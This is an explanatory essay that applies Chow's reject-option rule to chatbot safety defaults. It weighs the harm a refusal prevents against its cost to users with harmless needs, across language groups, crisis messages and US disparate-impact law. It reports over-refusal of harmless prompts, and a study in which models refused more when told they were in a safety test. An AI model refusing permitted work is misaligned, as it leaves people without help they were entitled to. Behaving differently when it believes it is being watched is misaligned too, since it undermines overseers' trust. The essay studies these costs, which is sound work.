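Pattern-recognition programs face a similar choice when they can decline to decide, and Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for making it. Suppose the program must read a handwritten digit that is either a 1 or a 7. A wrong reading costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and passing the digit to a person costs *c*. The expected cost of guessing is the chance that the program's best guess is wrong, so it should pass the digit on whenever that chance is greater than *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works out that with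 *c* = 0.2, the program should decide only when it is more than 80% sure.

A chatbot's default needs slightly different accounting, because declining costs the operator little and the user bears most of the loss. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged answer is harmful, *H* the harm the default prevents when it is, and *C* the cost of the default to a person with a harmless need. Letting the answer through does *pH* of harm on average. Replacing it does (1 − *p*)*C*. The operator should replace the answer only if:

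pH > (1 − p)C

Dividing both sides by *pC* gives a form that is easier to use:

H ÷ C > (1 − p) ÷ p

The right-hand side is the number of harmless exchanges flagged for each harmful one. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 950 harmful exchanges and 9,990 harmless ones, a ratio of about 10.5. The default does more good than harm only if the harm it prevents in each harmful exchange is more than about 10.5 times the harm it does to someone with a harmless question.

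Now add a second language group of the same size, with the same number of harmful messages but a false-positive rate of 4%.

| Group | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Cost to each harmless user | *H* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 950 | 9,990 | *C* | 10.5*C* |
| Second language | 950 | 39,960 | *C* | 42*C* |
| Second language, and users can't read the default | 950 | 39,960 | 2*C* | 84*C* |

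An operator that looked only at the total across both groups could miss the second group's loss. Suppose *H* is 50*C* and the second group can't read the default. In total, the default prevents 95,000*C* of harm and costs 89,910*C*, so it seems worth keeping. But 79,920*C* of that cost falls on the second group, where the default prevents only 47,500*C* of harm.

### Building C

*C* is an average over everyone with a harmless need who gets the default. A simple way to estimate it is:

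C = (chance of misunderstanding × loss from misunderstanding) + (chance of giving up × loss from giving up)

Someone who misunderstands the text and gives up as a result should count only once.

Suppose a benefits chatbot refuses to answer a harmless question. One user in five takes the refusal to mean that she isn't eligible, and loses an average of $50 before she learns otherwise. One in ten understands the message but stops looking, and loses an average of $200. The average cost per refusal, *C*, is then $10 + $20 = $30. With 10.5 harmless exchanges flagged for each harmful one, the fixed response is worth using only if each harmful answer would have cost more than about $315. Wrong advice that loses a family months of payments would easily cost more than that.

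The losses depend heavily on what other help the person has. A user who can walk into a benefits office may lose only an hour, while one who can phone only in her lunch break may lose her benefit payment. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of Chow's rule that can account for this difference by letting the cost of declining vary from case to case, but the operator rarely knows enough about each user to set that cost.

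### Borderline messages

A classifier usually gives each message a score, and the *p* in the example, about 8.7%, is an average over all the messages that score above the threshold. Messages with very high scores may nearly all be harmful, while those just above the threshold are mostly innocent. Suppose 1,000 of the flagged messages only just passed the threshold and 10 of them are harmful. The default is justified for that batch only if *H* exceeds 99*C*. If *H* is 50*C*, the default is justified for the flagged messages as a whole but not for those 1,000, so the operator should raise the threshold until the messages just above it meet the test.

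Data from Garg and colleagues give a rough idea of how the effects of extra strictness differ between languages. Telling the models that they were in a safety test raised refusals of harmful prompts by 10.6 percentage points in English and refusals of harmless prompts by 1.1 points. In the Indian languages, the increases were 14.4 and 4.5 points. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, the stricter models would refuse about 104 more harmless messages for each extra harmful one in English, and about 312 in the Indian languages. The increases for harmless prompts are noisy, so the threefold difference is only a rough estimate. But it suggests that an operator could reasonably tighten a safeguard in English and still be wrong to tighten it in Kannada.

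### Rare catastrophes

A large enough *H* can justify many false positives. Suppose one in a million flagged biology questions comes from someone who would use the answer to cause a $10 billion outbreak, and each block costs an honest biologist $500 of work. Answering a flagged question then causes $10,000 of expected harm, twenty times the cost of blocking it. The filter would be worth having even though almost everyone it blocks is an honest biologist.

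Nobody knows *p* to within a factor of a hundred. If the true figure is one in 100 million, the expected harm falls to $100 and the filter costs more than the harm it prevents. Tests of what models can do help a little. Weidener and colleagues cite one in which OpenAI's o3, now an old model, outperformed 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities, so the danger is plausible. But these tests don't show how many people would misuse the answers.

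*H* also covers only the harm that the default itself prevents. Three of the 19 models in the protein-design test failed to refuse even the clearly harmful prompts, so an attacker refused by one company's model can try another. If the other model is just as capable, the block prevents very little. A company with the most capable model has a better case for a broad filter than one whose model is no better than free alternatives, and it should review that case as the alternatives improve.

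### Who bears the harm

Chow's rule adds up losses that fall on different people. If 9,990 users each lose ten minutes, they lose 1,665 hours in total. Some people would accept that to prevent one serious injury to a stranger, however many users lost ten minutes, because they don't think small inconveniences can ever add up to an injury. Others would accept it only up to a certain number of users. The rule assumes that inconvenience and injury can be measured on a common scale, so it can't settle that disagreement.

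The comparison is easier when both losses fall on the same person. The mother with the feeding-tube instructions bears both the risk of a wrong translation and the risk of having none. A hospital could explain both risks and, where the law allows, let her choose. It can't offer her that choice when the harm would fall on somebody else.

Crisis messages need another term, because the person whom the check correctly flags is the one it is supposed to help, and the default may cost that person something too. If *D* is that cost, the operator should replace the answer only if:

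p(H − D) > (1 − p)C

If a bare phone number puts so many people off that *D* is half of *H*, the requirement in the first example doubles, from 10.5*C* to 21*C*. If *D* is larger than *H*, no level of accuracy can justify the default. The danger also varies between users, and chatbots already make some allowance for this. Nepal and colleagues found that after a change of subject, the odds that a chatbot would refer the user again were about ten times as high for users who had expressed an intention to act as for those who had expressed a passive wish to be dead.

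### Working without good numbers

Methods that weigh the cost of errors need cost information that is usually missing in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). One of the methods it reviews minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of declined cases below a fixed limit. An operator could adopt a similar limit, such as replacing no more than 1% of answers. But most of the replacements could still fall on one language group, so each group would need its own limit.

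Even a team that can't put a value on *H* or *C* can use the ratio as a rough test, and it can measure part of *C* with a fairly inexpensive survey. Suppose it contacted 400 people who had received the default after a harmless question, and most of them replied. If 10% had given up, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish a 10% rate from a 30% one.

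Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is no longer the best one when the estimates are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. These classes are categories that a program sorts things into, such as types of land in a satellite image, but a similar problem arises with groups of people. If a score of 0.7 means a 30% chance of harm in English and a 5% chance in Kannada, a single threshold treats very different risks as equal.

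### Thresholds by group

An operator might set separate thresholds for different groups for two reasons. The classifier may be less accurate for one group, so that a message with the same score is less likely to be harmful, or the fixed response may hurt that group more. Either is a reason to let more of the group's messages through, although more harmful ones will also get through.

Suppose a higher threshold for the second language cuts the classifier's false-positive rate from 4% to 1%, but also reduces the number of harmful messages it catches from 950 to 570 of the 1,000. The change spares 29,970 people the default and lets 380 more harmful answers through, or one for every 79 people spared. It does more good than harm if *H* is less than 79*C*. For users who can't read the default, that limit rises to 158*C*.

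This may not be fair to speakers of the second language. They would face the same false-positive rate as everyone else, but 430 harmful answers would get through in their language, compared with 50 in the first. If many of those answers help people write scam messages, the victims will probably speak the same language. The operator can't give both groups equal access and equal protection with a classifier that is worse in one language.

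Separate thresholds also raise a legal problem, because a company that adjusts its decisions by race or national origin may be accused of intentional discrimination. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a related argument in federal court against a New Jersey disparate-impact rule, saying it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A threshold based on the language of a message is probably easier to defend than one based on a guess about the sender's race, especially if the operator can show that the classifier is less accurate in that language. But language can stand in for national origin, so the operator would need legal advice.

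### US disparate-impact law in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped treating unequal effects as discrimination. An executive order of April 2025 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That December, the Justice Department removed it from its rules under Title VI, which covers federally funded programs. The Federal Register's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) explains that the department will now pursue only intentional discrimination, and argues that liability for unequal effects pressures organisations to consider race to even out their results. Private individuals can't bring these cases instead, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that they had no right to sue under the department's disparate-impact regulations.

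Other agencies have made similar changes. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its disparate-impact provisions (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department did the same in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims by August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

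The law is less settled in lending. The April 2026 rule against disparate-impact claims (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*) took effect on 21 July, but it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the law (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs was the second such case (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

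Housing law gives people more protection, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. In January 2026 the housing department, HUD, proposed to rescind its own disparate-impact regulations and leave the question to the courts, according to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*, but an agency can't overturn the 2015 ruling. The Act also covers home financing, according to HUD's notice in the Federal Register (2026), so a mortgage lender might still face a claim if its chatbot turned away far more speakers of one language.

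States can go further. Fourteen attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey's rule took effect in late 2025, and the mortgage bankers' lawyers call it the most aggressive in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). A lender's duty to look for unequal effects may therefore depend on where its customers live and what they are borrowing for.

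### Lowering C without loosening the check

An operator can often reduce the harm of a default response by rewording it, without changing the classifier. The benefits chatbot's refusal cost $30 per harmless user because some people misread it or gave up. Suppose the new text reads: "An automatic check stopped this answer. This does not mean you are ineligible. To ask a person, call this number." If this halves the chances of misreading and of giving up, *C* falls to $15, and the harm that each blocked harmful answer must prevent falls from about $315 to $158. The classifier still flags the same 10,940 exchanges and stops the same 950 harmful ones. The message doesn't reveal which words triggered the check, so it gives an attacker little help.

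The gain is larger for the second language group. Translating the default lowers the requirement from 84 times the original *C* to 42, and the better wording lowers it to 21. The operator would have to cut the false-positive rate from 4% to 1% to achieve as much through the classifier alone. That could take months, while a translator could probably finish three sentences in an afternoon.

Better ratings don't guarantee a lower *C*. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people much preferred a vague partial answer to a refusal, but a vague answer may lead fewer people to give up and more to misunderstand. The comparison below uses invented probabilities and assumes that giving up and misunderstanding each cost the user $100.

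| Default | Chance of misunderstanding | Chance of giving up | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 5% | 30% | $35 |
| Vague partial answer | 30% | 10% | $40 |
| Partial answer that states what is missing and where to get it | 5% | 10% | $15 |

On these figures, the vague answer is the worst of the three even though users might rate it well.

An operator can replace the invented figures with real ones by randomly assigning two versions of the default and asking people a few days later whether they got what they needed. It would need replies from about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 5% in the share who gave up. In the example, the classifier wrongly flags more than ten times that many people in each language.
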